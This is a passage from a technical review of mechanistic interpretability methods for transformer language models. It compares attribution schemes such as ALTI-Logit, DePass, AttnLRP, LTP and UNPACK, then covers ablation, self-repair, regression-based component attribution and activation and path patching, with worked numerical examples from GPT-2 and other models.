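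Rollout treats a position's attention weight as the share of information it supplies, which is wrong when its value vector is close to zero. Many models give the first token a large attention weight although the heads copy almost nothing from it. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, compared two ways of dividing credit on 50 IOI prompts in GPT-2 small. The first token ranked as most important on 32% of prompts when they used only attention weights and neuron activations, and on none when they also accounted for what each position or neuron wrote.

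Norm-based analysis, which Goro Kobayashi and colleagues introduced in 2020, accounts for the value vectors as well as the attention weights. It scores position $j$ by the length of the vector the head takes from it, $\lVert \alpha_j x_j W_V W_O\rVert$, so a large weight on a tiny value vector produces a low score. The score ignores direction, so it doesn't show when contributions cancel. If one position contributes $(3,0)$ and another $(-3,0)$, the head writes nothing, but each position gets a score of 3. The score also doesn't depend on which token the model predicts.

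ALTI-Logit measures how much each input token contributes to a particular prediction. In *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) first calculate how much each position adds to a token's logit through each layer's attention. They then divide that amount among the input tokens according to how much of each token the position contains, which they estimate by multiplying mixing proportions across layers, as in rollout. In their example, two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The word "upon" makes up half of the first position's vector and a quarter of the second's, so its contribution is 5 + 1 = 6.

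ALTI-Logit holds attention weights and normalisation constant. It credits a feed-forward layer with whatever that layer adds to the logit, but doesn't trace that credit back to tokens. In GPT-2 small, it identified the words that determine a sentence's grammar more reliably than gradient methods or deleting tokens did. For "A report about the Impressionists has", it gave "report" the most credit for the model's preference for "has" over "have". But this test assumes that the model relies on the word that determines the grammar, so a correct explanation would score lower if the model used something else.

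### Keeping the vectors separate

Mixing proportions reduce a whole vector to a single number at every layer. *DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by splitting the vector at each position into one part per input token and carrying the parts through the model without merging them. At the end it converts each part into its effect on the prediction, so it never needs to add up vector lengths. Its attributions still follow only what attention carries between positions, and they take the attention weights as given.

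Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, extended this approach to language models that generate text. Their method can start from input tokens, attention heads, neurons or any other division of the stream. DePass runs the model once and records all the attention weights, neuron activations and normalisation factors. It then sends the parts through the network again with those numbers frozen. Each attention head multiplies every part by the same recorded weights. For a neuron, DePass looks at how much each part $m$ contributed to the neuron's input, $p_m$, and gives it this fraction of the neuron's output:

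$$\frac{e^{p_m}}{\sum_{m'}e^{p_{m'}}}$$

The fractions sum to 1, so the parts still add up exactly to the model's vector at every layer, but the fractions don't necessarily reflect how responsible each part is for the output. Suppose one part contributes 2 to a neuron's input and ten others contribute 0. The first part alone activates the neuron, but the formula gives it 42% of the output and divides the other 58% among the ten parts that did nothing. A part that lowered the neuron's input would also get a positive share of its output.

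Even so, the attributions were useful. Hong and colleagues gave chat models false information before a factual question and trained a simple classifier to detect untruthfulness from the model's activations. They used DePass to find the tokens that contributed most to an "untruthful" reading, then masked those tokens. The false information had lowered the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 57.5% to 10.2%, and masking raised it to 43.1%. An earlier method that masked the same number of tokens raised it to only 25.7%. On a multiple-choice dataset, however, the earlier method did better for both Qwen2 models. For the smaller one, it reached 60.1%, compared with 51.9% for DePass.

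### What freezing leaves out

Freezing gives exact sums because it removes the steps that can't be split into separate terms. Once $\alpha_j$ is a constant, a head's output $\sum_j \alpha_j x_j W_V W_O$ is linear in the vectors $x_j$. Each $x_j$ is a sum of component outputs (after normalisation with a fixed $\sigma$), so the head's output divides into one term per component and position, with no remainder. A neuron's output is then a known vector, so any set of fractions that sum to 1 divides it exactly.

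Freezing the attention weights gives no credit to the components that determined them. In the IOI circuit, the S-Inhibition heads turn the Name Movers' attention away from "John". Suppose that a Name Mover puts a weight of 0.9 on "Mary" and 0.1 on "John", and that a full unit of weight on "Mary" would add 1 to the logit difference, while a full unit on "John" would subtract 1. The head then contributes 0.8. If it would attend equally to both names without the S-Inhibition heads, and so contribute nothing, those heads are responsible for the entire 0.8. With frozen weights, however, the components that wrote at "Mary" get 0.9, those that wrote at "John" get −0.1, and the S-Inhibition heads, which write at "to", get nothing. These credits sum to exactly 0.8, but a researcher who used them to predict the effect of removing the S-Inhibition heads would predict no change in this Name Mover. Attribution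 graphs, which use learned features as their parts, usually freeze attention as well.

### Sending credit to queries and keys

Some methods try to credit the components that set the weights. Several build on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from a logit and passes its value back one layer at a time. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, set out its rules. At a linear layer, each input receives credit in proportion to what it added to each output:

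$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

Here $z_i$ is an input, $w_{ij}$ is the weight connecting it to output $z_j$, and $R$ is the credit. In practice, a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. A nonlinear activation function passes its credit on unchanged. The first versions for transformers treated the attention weights as constants, so they assigned all of a head's credit to the values.

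AttnLRP, which Reduan Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, splits the credit for each product equally between its two factors. The attention weights now receive credit, which must pass through the softmax to reach the queries and keys. For this step AttnLRP multiplies each score by its gradient, so it runs into attention self-repair. In the example with scores of 5, 5 and 0, the values and the weights each receive half of the 0.997 output. Only about 0.008 of credit then passes from the weights to the scores, and the other 0.49 is lost. Arras and colleagues defend such losses by arguing that a softmax produces positive weights even when every score is zero, so part of its output resembles a constant that no input caused. This is a reasonable accounting rule, but it leaves the queries and keys with less than 2% of the credit for weights that they determined.

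These methods divide up a starting number, so the choice of that number also affects the result. Adding a constant to every logit changes that number without changing the model's probabilities, and GPT-2's logits are around −100. When Chen and colleagues applied AttnLRP to the raw logit, its ranking of input tokens passed a masking test on 6% of sentences. When they subtracted the average logit first, it passed on 99%.

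Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, let the researcher choose how to divide credit. Their method, LTP, sends the direction of the predicted token backwards through the model, and the researcher sets how much passes through the values and how much through the queries and keys. A similar setting applies to the feed-forward layers of newer models, where one projection of the stream gates another. By default, LTP gives half the credit to the content and half to the queries, keys and gates that control it.

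Jantsch and colleagues compared it with older methods on Llama-3.1-8B, using questions of fact, questions about a passage and film reviews. They blanked out the tokens that each method ranked highest, which should destroy the prediction, and then blanked out all the others, which should preserve it. The score is the probability preserved in the second test minus the probability left in the first, averaged over different numbers of tokens:

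| Method | Facts | Passages | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Attention in the last layer | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
| Attention rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| DePass | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

Rollout did worse than the last layer's raw attention on all three datasets and worse than chance on the first, so its success in a small encoder did not extend to these tests. DePass was competitive where the answer depended on a short stretch of text but did badly on reviews, where evidence is spread over many words. Jantsch and colleagues think LTP led on reviews because it tracks both the content and the queries, keys and gates that control it, instead of scoring tokens by attention alone.

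In tests of different ways to divide the credit, rankings of input tokens were most accurate when content received 50% to 70%, while rankings of heads and neurons were most accurate when it received only about 20%. The architecture does not determine content's share. The results suggest that methods with frozen weights, which in effect give content all the credit in attention layers, are especially unreliable for ranking components.

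LTP's rankings also agreed fairly well with direct interventions. On IOI, Jantsch and colleagues replaced the output of each of the model's 1,024 heads with its output on a different prompt and measured the effect. These effects had a correlation of 0.80 with LTP's scores. The rank correlation was 0.91 among heads with a noticeable effect but 0.39 over all heads, because about 900 of them hardly mattered and their order was mostly noise. In a separate masking test on the same task, ranking heads by the size of their activations did slightly better than LTP overall.

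### UNPACK

Chen and colleagues make the strongest case for a frozen graph. Their method, UNPACK, freezes the attention weights and neuron activations but still assigns credit to the components that produce them. It treats attention heads and feed-forward layers as the same kind of lookup. A head retrieves a weighted sum of values from different positions, and a feed-forward layer retrieves a weighted sum of its neurons' output vectors. Both outputs have the form $\sum_i \phi_i U_i$, where $U_i$ is the vector in entry $i$ and $\phi_i$ is its weight.

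UNPACK starts with each component's direct logit attribution. It divides a component's credit $I$ among the entries according to how much each one wrote in the relevant direction $d$:

$$I_i=I\,\frac{\phi_i\,(U_i\cdot d)}{\sum_k\phi_k\,(U_k\cdot d)}$$

At the model's output, $d$ is the direction that raises the predicted token's logit. In earlier layers, $d$ is the direction of the layer's own output.

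UNPACK next passes an entry's credit to the earlier components that produced it. It splits an attention head's credit equally among three groups: the components that built the query, those that built the key and those that built the value. A neuron's output vector is a fixed parameter of the model, so all of the neuron's credit goes to the components that contributed to its input. Within each group, UNPACK divides credit in proportion to each component's contribution. It can do this for queries and keys because their product can be written as a sum over the components that built either one. UNPACK repeats these steps for every component that received credit until all the credit has reached the input embeddings.

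Attention self-repair does not make the credit vanish in UNPACK, because UNPACK never takes a gradient through the softmax. In the three-position example, each of the first two positions passes two thirds of its half to the query and key. But nothing in the model makes the split equal. The proportional division can also be unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because the denominator is then close to zero. Chen and colleagues set a minimum for the denominator. Without it, the token rankings were no better than chance, while any minimum from 0.2 to 2 times the sum of the absolute contributions worked.

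To test the connections between components, Chen and colleagues computed how strongly each component feeds into later attention heads or feed-forward layers. They then subtracted the component's vector from the input of those layers and measured how much worse the model predicted ordinary text. In five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the rank correlation between connection strength and the worsening in prediction, among components of the same layer, was between 0.72 and 0.86 for attention and between 0.86 and 0.96 for feed-forward layers.

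These correlations support the connection scores, which Chen and colleagues compute before propagating any credit, but they don't test the recursion or the equal split. For feed-forward layers, the score is just the length of the component's vector after multiplication by the layer's first matrix, so the correlation mostly shows that removing a larger input does more damage.

The evidence for the recursion comes from the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues had used interventions to show which heads feed which, and whether they do so through queries, keys or values. Chen and colleagues started the recursion at the receiving heads on 100 prompts and ranked the earlier heads, leaving out the first layer:

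| Connection | Branch | Median rank of best head | How often it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-Inhibition to Name Mover | Query | 1 | 100% |
| S-Inhibition to Name Mover | Key | 10 | 48% |
| Duplicate Token to S-Inhibition | Value | 1 | 95% |
| Induction to S-Inhibition | Value | 2 | 96% |
| Previous Token to Induction | Key | 3 | 98% |

Wang and colleagues found all of these connections except the one through the keys, which UNPACK also ranks low. So with a single run per prompt, a frozen graph can recover the S-Inhibition heads' influence on attention, which a graph that follows only values misses.

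UNPACK also did well in a masking test on 300 ordinary sentences, scoring 0.085 compared with 0.066 for AttnLRP and about zero for a random ranking. A method called Information Flow Routes scored 0.084, even though its token scores are never negative and do not depend on which word it is supposed to explain. A high score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a method has explained why the model predicted one word rather than another.

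The results for IOI depend on leaving out layer 0, the first layer. When Chen and colleagues included it, first-layer heads took the top places in most rankings. To test whether this credit was specific to the IOI task, the researchers wrote matching control prompts with three different names, so that there was no repeated name for the circuit to detect. On the controls, components that Wang and colleagues had identified in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the sources of credit 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while first-layer components appeared about as often as before. In the rankings for the Name Movers, the five strongest first-layer heads together received 55% of the credit on IOI prompts and 61% on the controls. The top S-Inhibition head's share fell from 1.5% to 0.6%.

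Chen and colleagues conclude that first-layer components act like a constant bias, contributing to every prompt whether or not the task is present. The proportional division may also inflate their credit. If a component adds the same amount to the attention score of every position, the softmax weights don't change, but UNPACK still credits the component for its share of the score. The connection scores avoid this by measuring only how much a component's contribution varies between positions. One of the five first-layer heads is a Duplicate Token head in the IOI circuit, yet its share rose from 13% to 17% when there was no duplicate.

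Separating the task from the background therefore required a second set of prompts, which UNPACK was meant to make unnecessary. Chen and colleagues had no such prompts for a task in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Earlier interventions had established four claims about which components feed which in the circuit for this task. For each claim, the highest-ranked component it named had a median rank between 2 and 3.5 when UNPACK left out the first layer and the embeddings, but between 4 and 10 when it included them. Some of the other named components ranked much lower, including a head with a median rank of 31 even without the first layer.

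## How the rest of the model responds when a component is removed

The methods described so far divide up the output of an intact model. To find out what the model would do without a component, a researcher can ablate it and run the model again. The result depends on what the researcher puts in the component's place and on how later components respond to the change.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

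Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros, which few components ever produce on their own. A head might write nearly the same vector on every prompt, with small variations that carry information. Later layers can depend on the constant part much as they depend on a learned bias, and zero ablation removes that part along with the information. Wang and colleagues suspected this was why zero ablation gave them noisy results, and used mean ablation instead.

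Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes only the information that varies across the set, so the choice of set determines what the experiment tests. Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with the same templates but three unrelated names. Averaging over the IOI prompts themselves would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, because that is true of all of them. The average may also be a vector that the component never outputs. For example, if a head outputs $(1,0)$ on half the prompts and $(-1,0)$ on the other half, its mean is $(0,0)$.

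Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt, usually chosen at random. This tests how much the model's prediction depends on the component having processed the original prompt rather than another. The replacement is a vector the component can produce, but it carries information about the other prompt, so researchers average the results over several replacement prompts.

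All three methods can put the model in a state that no prompt would produce, because one component's output is no longer consistent with the other activations. Rushing and Nanda (2024) warn in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that models don't encounter such states in training, so their responses may be erratic and easy to misread.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues discovered self-repair while checking whether they had missed any Name Movers. They ablated all three at once, and to their surprise the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then looked for heads that had begun to affect the logits directly, and called the eight strongest Backup Name Movers.

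These eight heads behaved in different ways before the ablation. Four closely resembled Name Movers, and two attended equally to both names and copied them. One mostly copied the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout, a training technique that randomly sets activations to zero, had made the model robust to losing parts.

### The Hydra effect

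McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model from the Chinchilla family. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played, and calculated each layer's direct logit attribution for the model's top token. They then ablated each layer by replacing its activations with those from 15 other prompts.

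McGrath and colleagues expected ablation to do at least as much damage as the direct score implied, since it also removes information that later layers use. It did less damage for most layers and prompts. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute much more to the top token. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

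Late feed-forward layers, which normally lowered the top token's score, also responded by lowering it less when an attention layer that promoted the token was removed. Suppose the removed layer had contributed 2 to a logit, but the logit falls by only 0.6. Another attention layer's contribution may have risen by 1.4, or a feed-forward layer's may have gone from −1.4 to 0. Both changes produce the same logit, but only in the first case has another layer taken over part of the removed layer's role.

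The responses were strongest at middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the loss. Compensation was most regular at layer 23 of 32, where a straight-line fit to the attention layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation. Almost all of that compensation came from feed-forward layers erasing less. McGrath and colleagues held the normalisation factor fixed when calculating direct effects, so they did not measure how much normalisation contributed to the recovery.

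### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda studied smaller components and a much wider range of text. They used resample ablation on individual heads in several model families, with up to a million tokens from The Pile, a large training dataset. They defined self-repair as the change in the right token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect:

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta z-\Delta \mathrm{DE}$$

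If a head contributes 0.5 directly and ablating it lowers the logit by 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

On the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect, many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model recovered almost nothing, and sometimes it recovered more than it had lost, so ablation improved the prediction. For some heads with large direct effects, the size of the effect had no clear relationship to the damage from ablation.

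Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair. In that model, the attention heads and feed-forward layer of each block run side by side, so only the final normalisation comes after those heads. If $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ are its scaling factors before and after the ablation, then

$$\Delta z=\left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}-1\right)z+\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta \mathrm{DE}$$

Suppose that the right token's logit is 15, and that ablating the head removes its contribution of 0.5 and shrinks the stream enough to make $\sigma/\sigma'$ 1.02. The rescaling adds 0.30 and the loss of the head subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The drop is smaller than 0.5 because the model divides the remaining contributions by a smaller number, not because another component has compensated for the head. Measuring the difference between two logits largely avoids this problem. If they are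 3 apart, the rescaling adds only 0.06 to the difference.

The type of ablation affects how often this happens. For one head in Pythia-160M, $\sigma/\sigma'$ was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head in the model's last layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had supported that token.

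Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, after limiting each token's figure to between 0 and 100%. Elsewhere in their paper, they describe the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. They advise readers to treat the estimate as a sign that normalisation matters, not as a precise measurement.

Much of the remaining self-repair came from a few neurons that had been erasing the head's contribution and erased less once the head was removed. In Llama-7B, the most important of the 11,008 neurons in the last feed-forward layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons responsible varied with the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens with the most self-repair. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair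 is unlikely to have a single explanation.

Rushing and Nanda also discussed a more speculative idea, that each layer reduces whatever error the earlier layers have left in the prediction. Several heads could then do the same job, and a later one would do it if an earlier one had not. In support of this, they found that the Backup Name Movers began copying names when given the residual stream that the Name Movers normally read. However, previous-token and induction heads did not seem to show self-repair.

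### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair has a single explanation. In their account, the components that seem to compensate were already counteracting the ablated component in the normal run, and ablation removes the signal they were counteracting.

Ahmad and colleagues tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, on judging whether a statement was true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed in one fact and had the opposite answer. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the preference for the right answer.

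They varied the core's activation by degrees. Suppose that a core neuron's activation is $a$ on a statement and $a'$ on its partner. With $m$ as the midpoint of the two and $\Delta=a'-a$, the dose $\lambda$ sets the activation to

$$a(\lambda)=m-\frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta$$

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, −1 replaces it with the partner's value, and 0 sets it to the midpoint between the two, where it no longer distinguishes true from false.

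Every ablation of such a neuron corresponds to a dose. Suppose the activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Zero ablation of the true statement is a dose of −2, which goes past the value for "false". On the false statement it is a dose of +2, which strengthens the signal for "false". Mean ablation over a balanced set sets the activation to 2, a dose of 0. Resample ablation from this pair gives a dose of either +1, which changes nothing, or −1, which reverses the signal. In the real data, the dose from mean ablation was close to 0 on average, but its magnitude reached 5.1 for some pairs whose two activations were close together.

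To measure how later parts of the model respond, Ahmad and colleagues nested one intervention inside another. They first set the core to the same chosen dose on a statement and its partner. They then replaced the activation of a later neuron, or of another direction in the weights, with its value on the partner statement. The fall in the model's margin for the right answer is that direction's contribution, $E$, at this dose. The core's own effect cancels out because the core is at the same dose when the margin is measured before and after the replacement.

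For 68 of the 81 directions downstream of the core, the contribution depended reliably on the dose and roughly followed a straight line:

$$E(\lambda)=\mathrm{own}+\gamma\lambda$$

Here $\mathrm{own}$ is what the direction contributes when the core is neutral, and $\gamma$ is how strongly it responds to the core. $\gamma$ was positive for 16 directions, which Ahmad and colleagues call relays because they pass the core's signal on, and negative for the other 52, which they call counterweights.

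One counterweight in the Gemma model had an $\mathrm{own}$ of about −0.22 and a $\gamma$ of about −0.73. By the formula, it contributes −0.95 in the normal run and −0.22 when the core is neutral. If the core were neutralised in an ablation, this rise of 0.73 would count as self-repair, even though the neuron is only opposing the answer less.

Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at ½ and −½, where the typical error was 9% of a direction's range. The size of $\gamma$ also correlated with how closely the core's output matched the direction's input weights (rank correlation 0.55 to 0.82, depending on the model). A researcher could therefore estimate from the weights alone which directions would respond most strongly.

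Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on the IOI circuit, using two of the Name Movers as the core. Seven of the ten circuit heads in later layers followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights: five Backup Name Movers, the third Name Mover and one Negative Name Mover. The Negative Name Mover had the steepest slope, seven times that of the next steepest. Two other backup heads hardly responded. The last head, the other Negative Name Mover, followed a curve, which became a straight line when they also controlled the first Negative Name Mover.

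They infer that nothing switches on after an ablation. A component that switched on would stay flat until the core's signal had weakened enough and then rise, and they did not see this pattern. But the same line can also be written as

$$E(\lambda)=(\mathrm{own}+\gamma)-\gamma(1-\lambda)$$

The first term is the contribution in the normal run, and the second grows in proportion to the signal removed. For a counterweight, this fits gradual compensation as well as it fits the release of an existing opposition. A component with a negative slope doesn't necessarily oppose the answer in the normal run, because a large enough $\mathrm{own}$ makes its total contribution positive. The results are good evidence against a sudden switch in these components, but they don't rule out gradual compensation.

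The line is also only an approximation. Interpolating between neighbouring measurements predicted the responses at half doses better than the fitted line did, so the responses curve slightly. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that other smooth curves could fit, and that some components might normally be inactive and respond only to ablation. The responses level off outside the dose range of −1 to 1, and mean ablation of one of the two Name Movers fell outside that range on 40% of prompt pairs.

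The main experiment covers a single task with one-word answers. Its directions promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for other components. In the cases Ahmad and colleagues checked, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's larger figure, because deleting a signal usually shrinks the residual stream, while swapping it for its opposite does not necessarily do so.

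### Fitting a sum to many ablations

Additive scores can still be useful when a model self-repairs. If self-repair restores 70% of a component's effect, the measured effect is about a third of what it would otherwise be. When Chen and colleagues cut components' connections in Pythia-6.9B, some effects were more than 10,000 times larger than others. With differences this large, a threefold error rarely changes which components look important. Rushing and Nanda make a similar argument in defence of circuit analysis.

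Additive scores can also take some of the model's response into account if researchers fit them to ablations of many components at once. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, do this with a method called COAR (component attribution via regression). They ablate random sets of components, record the output each time, and use linear regression to find a score $w_c$ for each component and a constant $b$ such that

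$$f(C')\approx b+\sum_{c\notin C'}w_c$$

Here $f(C')$ is the model's output after they ablate the set $C'$. They then test the scores on new random sets.

For GPT-2, the components were 64,512 vectors of weights. Shah and colleagues set a random 2.5% of them (about 1,600) to zero and measured the model's average margin for the right next token in a short story. They did this 200,000 times for each of 1,000 stories. On new sets of the same size, the margins predicted by the sum had an average correlation of 0.85 with the actual margins. For Phi-2, a larger model tested on yes-or-no questions about a passage, the correlation was 0.66, so the sum explained a little under half of the variance.

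COAR predicted the model's outputs much better than ablating components one at a time and adding up the effects. In an image classifier with 5% of the filters ablated, its predictions had a correlation of 0.65 with the actual outputs, compared with 0.34 for the sum of separate effects. With 10% ablated, the correlations were 0.48 and 0.10. COAR's scores were also useful for editing models. In a classifier of bird images with 22,720 filters, ablating 210 that COAR had identified raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of images from 64% to 83% without lowering overall accuracy.

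But a COAR score is a component's average effect in a model that has already lost many other parts, so it depends on how many the researcher removes. The two lamps from earlier make this clear. If each switch is off at random, independently of the other, regression gives these scores:

| | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Actual cost of removing one switch | 0 | 1 |
| Actual cost of removing both | 1 | 1 |
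| Score per switch, each off 5% of the time | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Score per switch, each off 50% of the time | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The scores fitted at 5% come close to the loss from removing one switch, but they wrongly predict that removing both will cause a loss of 0.1 in the OR lamp and 1.9 in the AND lamp. The scores fitted at 50% correctly predict the loss from removing both but are wrong about removing one. Shah and colleagues found a similar pattern in an image classifier. Scores they fitted with 5% of components ablated better predicted the effects of small ablations, and scores fitted with 10% ablated better predicted the effects of large ones.

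A high average correlation can also hide strong interactions between particular components. When 2.5% of components are removed at random, both members of a given pair are missing in only about one run in 1,600. A component and its backup could therefore compensate for each other almost perfectly without changing the overall fit much, and the scores would badly underestimate the effect of removing both. Shah and colleagues suggest using decision trees or other nonlinear models to capture more of these interactions.

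Another option is to report interactions separately. For a head $H$ and a feed-forward layer $M$, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) uses the measure

$$\frac{|\Delta_{HM}-\Delta_H-\Delta_M|}{|\Delta_H|+|\Delta_M|}$$

where each $\Delta$ is the effect of ablating the components in its subscript. The measure is 0 if the effects add up and 0.5 for the AND lamp. For the OR lamp, however, it divides by zero, because neither switch has any effect alone. It therefore fails when two components are perfect backups for each other.

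Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this by averaging a component's effect over every order in which the components could be added to an empty model. With two components, each one gets its effect when added alone plus half of the interaction. Each switch again gets ½ in both lamps (1 − ½ for OR, 0 + ½ for AND), so a researcher has to keep the interaction terms to tell the lamps apart. Keeping them is feasible for the 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, but Shah and colleagues' division of the same model has about two billion pairs.

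*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) computes a score of this kind for attention heads, also leaving out interactions among three or more. But it derives the terms from how unpredictable the heads' attention patterns are on 500 maths problems, not from the effects of ablation. Two heads that attend to the same positions may still write different vectors, so these scores cannot show whether one head would make up for the loss of the other.

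## Activation patching and its interaction terms

Activation patching makes a more controlled change than most ablations. It replaces a component's activation in one run with its activation from a run on a carefully chosen second prompt, then measures how the output changes. As with ablation, every later layer responds to the change, so patching measures an effect instead of calculating a share from the intact model. That effect still depends on the state of the rest of the model, which differs between the two usual ways of patching.

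### Clean, corrupted and patched runs

The method needs a clean prompt, which elicits the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which resembles it but does not. For the sentence about Mary and John, the corrupted prompt might be the same sentence with three unrelated names. The researcher then follows these steps:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the activations.
2. Run it again on one of the prompts, but overwrite one component's activation with the value saved from the other prompt.
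3. Let all later layers compute as usual.
4. Compare the output, usually the logit difference, with that of the unpatched run on the same prompt.

Researchers then repeat steps 2 to 4 for each component. Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks. Denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run to see whether the behaviour returns. Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as testing whether an activation is necessary and denoising as testing whether it is sufficient, and warn that neither result implies the other.

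They illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron detects the combination and raises the score of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising identifies the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because restoring the head's output doesn't help while "Peace" is still replaced by a random word. Restoring the neuron works because its saved activation reflects what the earlier components did on the clean prompt.

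Patching can only detect components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. To find where a model looks up the Colosseum's location, a researcher could pair "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in". Pairing the Colosseum prompt with its Italian translation would reveal components that track the language. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" in the IOI sentence would hide components that signal only that some name is repeated, while using three unrelated names would reveal them.

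### Patching one connection

Patching a whole component changes the input of everything after it. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced to find the IOI circuit, changes only what one component passes to another. For example, to test whether an S-Inhibition head affects a Name Mover's query, a researcher runs the clean prompt with the S-Inhibition head's output corrupted and every other attention head held at its clean value. This gives the query that the Name Mover would compute if only the S-Inhibition head had changed. The researcher then reruns the clean prompt, gives the Name Mover this query, and recomputes everything after it.

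Wang and colleagues let the feed-forward layers between the two heads respond, so a "direct" connection in their circuit can pass through those layers. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a version that doesn't hold the other components fixed. With this version, a large effect shows that one head influences the output through another, but the influence may have passed through other heads between them.

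*MURANO* (2026), a paper on software for interpretability experiments, repeated the test on GPT-2 small. Corrupting what the S-Inhibition heads pass to the Name Movers' queries reduced the logit difference for two of the three Name Movers, as the published account of this connection predicts. The reductions were 29% and 23% of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. For the third Name Mover, L9H6 (head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero), the same corruption raised the logit difference by 5%, contrary to that account.

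Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. In a model with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, that each add their output to the stream, the final stream is

$$x+f_0(x)+f_1\big(x+f_0(x)\big)$$

The input $x$ appears four times, once for each path through the model. Giving every occurrence its own label turns this into

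$$x_0+f_0(x_1)+f_1\big(x_2+f_0(x_3)\big)$$

A researcher can now corrupt $x_3$ alone, which changes only the path that runs through both layers. To test an explanation in which certain paths are important, the researcher gives those paths the clean input and all the others a corrupted input. If the explanation is right, the output should stay the same.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this to test the standard account of induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding what followed its earlier occurrence. In a two-layer model without feed-forward layers, they allowed the induction heads to use only the paths named in the simplest version of the account. A score of 0% meant the explanation did no better than corrupting everything that passes through the induction heads, and 100% meant it reproduced the model's loss on every token. Restricting the heads' values, queries or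 keys separately gave scores of 64%, 49% and 53%, but restricting all three together gave only 28%. Adding paths through first-layer heads that attend to their own position, among other changes, raised the combined score to 49%.

### Separating the component from its interaction

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues showed in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that noising and denoising measure different quantities. Let $a$ be the clean prompt, $a'$ the corrupted prompt and $M$ the component. $Y(a)$ is the output of the clean run, and $Y(a,M(a'))$ is the output when the model runs on the clean prompt with $M$ at its corrupted value. Noising measures the natural indirect effect, or NIE:

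$$\mathrm{NIE}=Y(a)-Y(a,M(a'))$$

Denoising measures the pure indirect effect, or PIE:

$$\mathrm{PIE}=Y(a',M(a))-Y(a')$$

The difference between them is the interaction, INT:

$$\mathrm{INT}=Y(a)-Y(a',M(a))-Y(a,M(a'))+Y(a')$$

It follows that NIE = PIE + INT. (These names come from the statistics of causal mediation and vary between authors. Judea Pearl's original definition of the NIE corresponds to what Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the PIE.)

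The lamps with two switches show how the formula works. Let the component be switch A, with both switches on in the clean run and both off in the corrupted run:

| | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Clean output, $Y(a)$ | 1 | 1 |
| Only A on, $Y(a',M(a))$ | 1 | 0 |
| Only B on, $Y(a,M(a'))$ | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted output, $Y(a')$ | 0 | 0 |
| Noising effect, NIE | 0 | 1 |
| Denoising effect, PIE | 1 | 0 |
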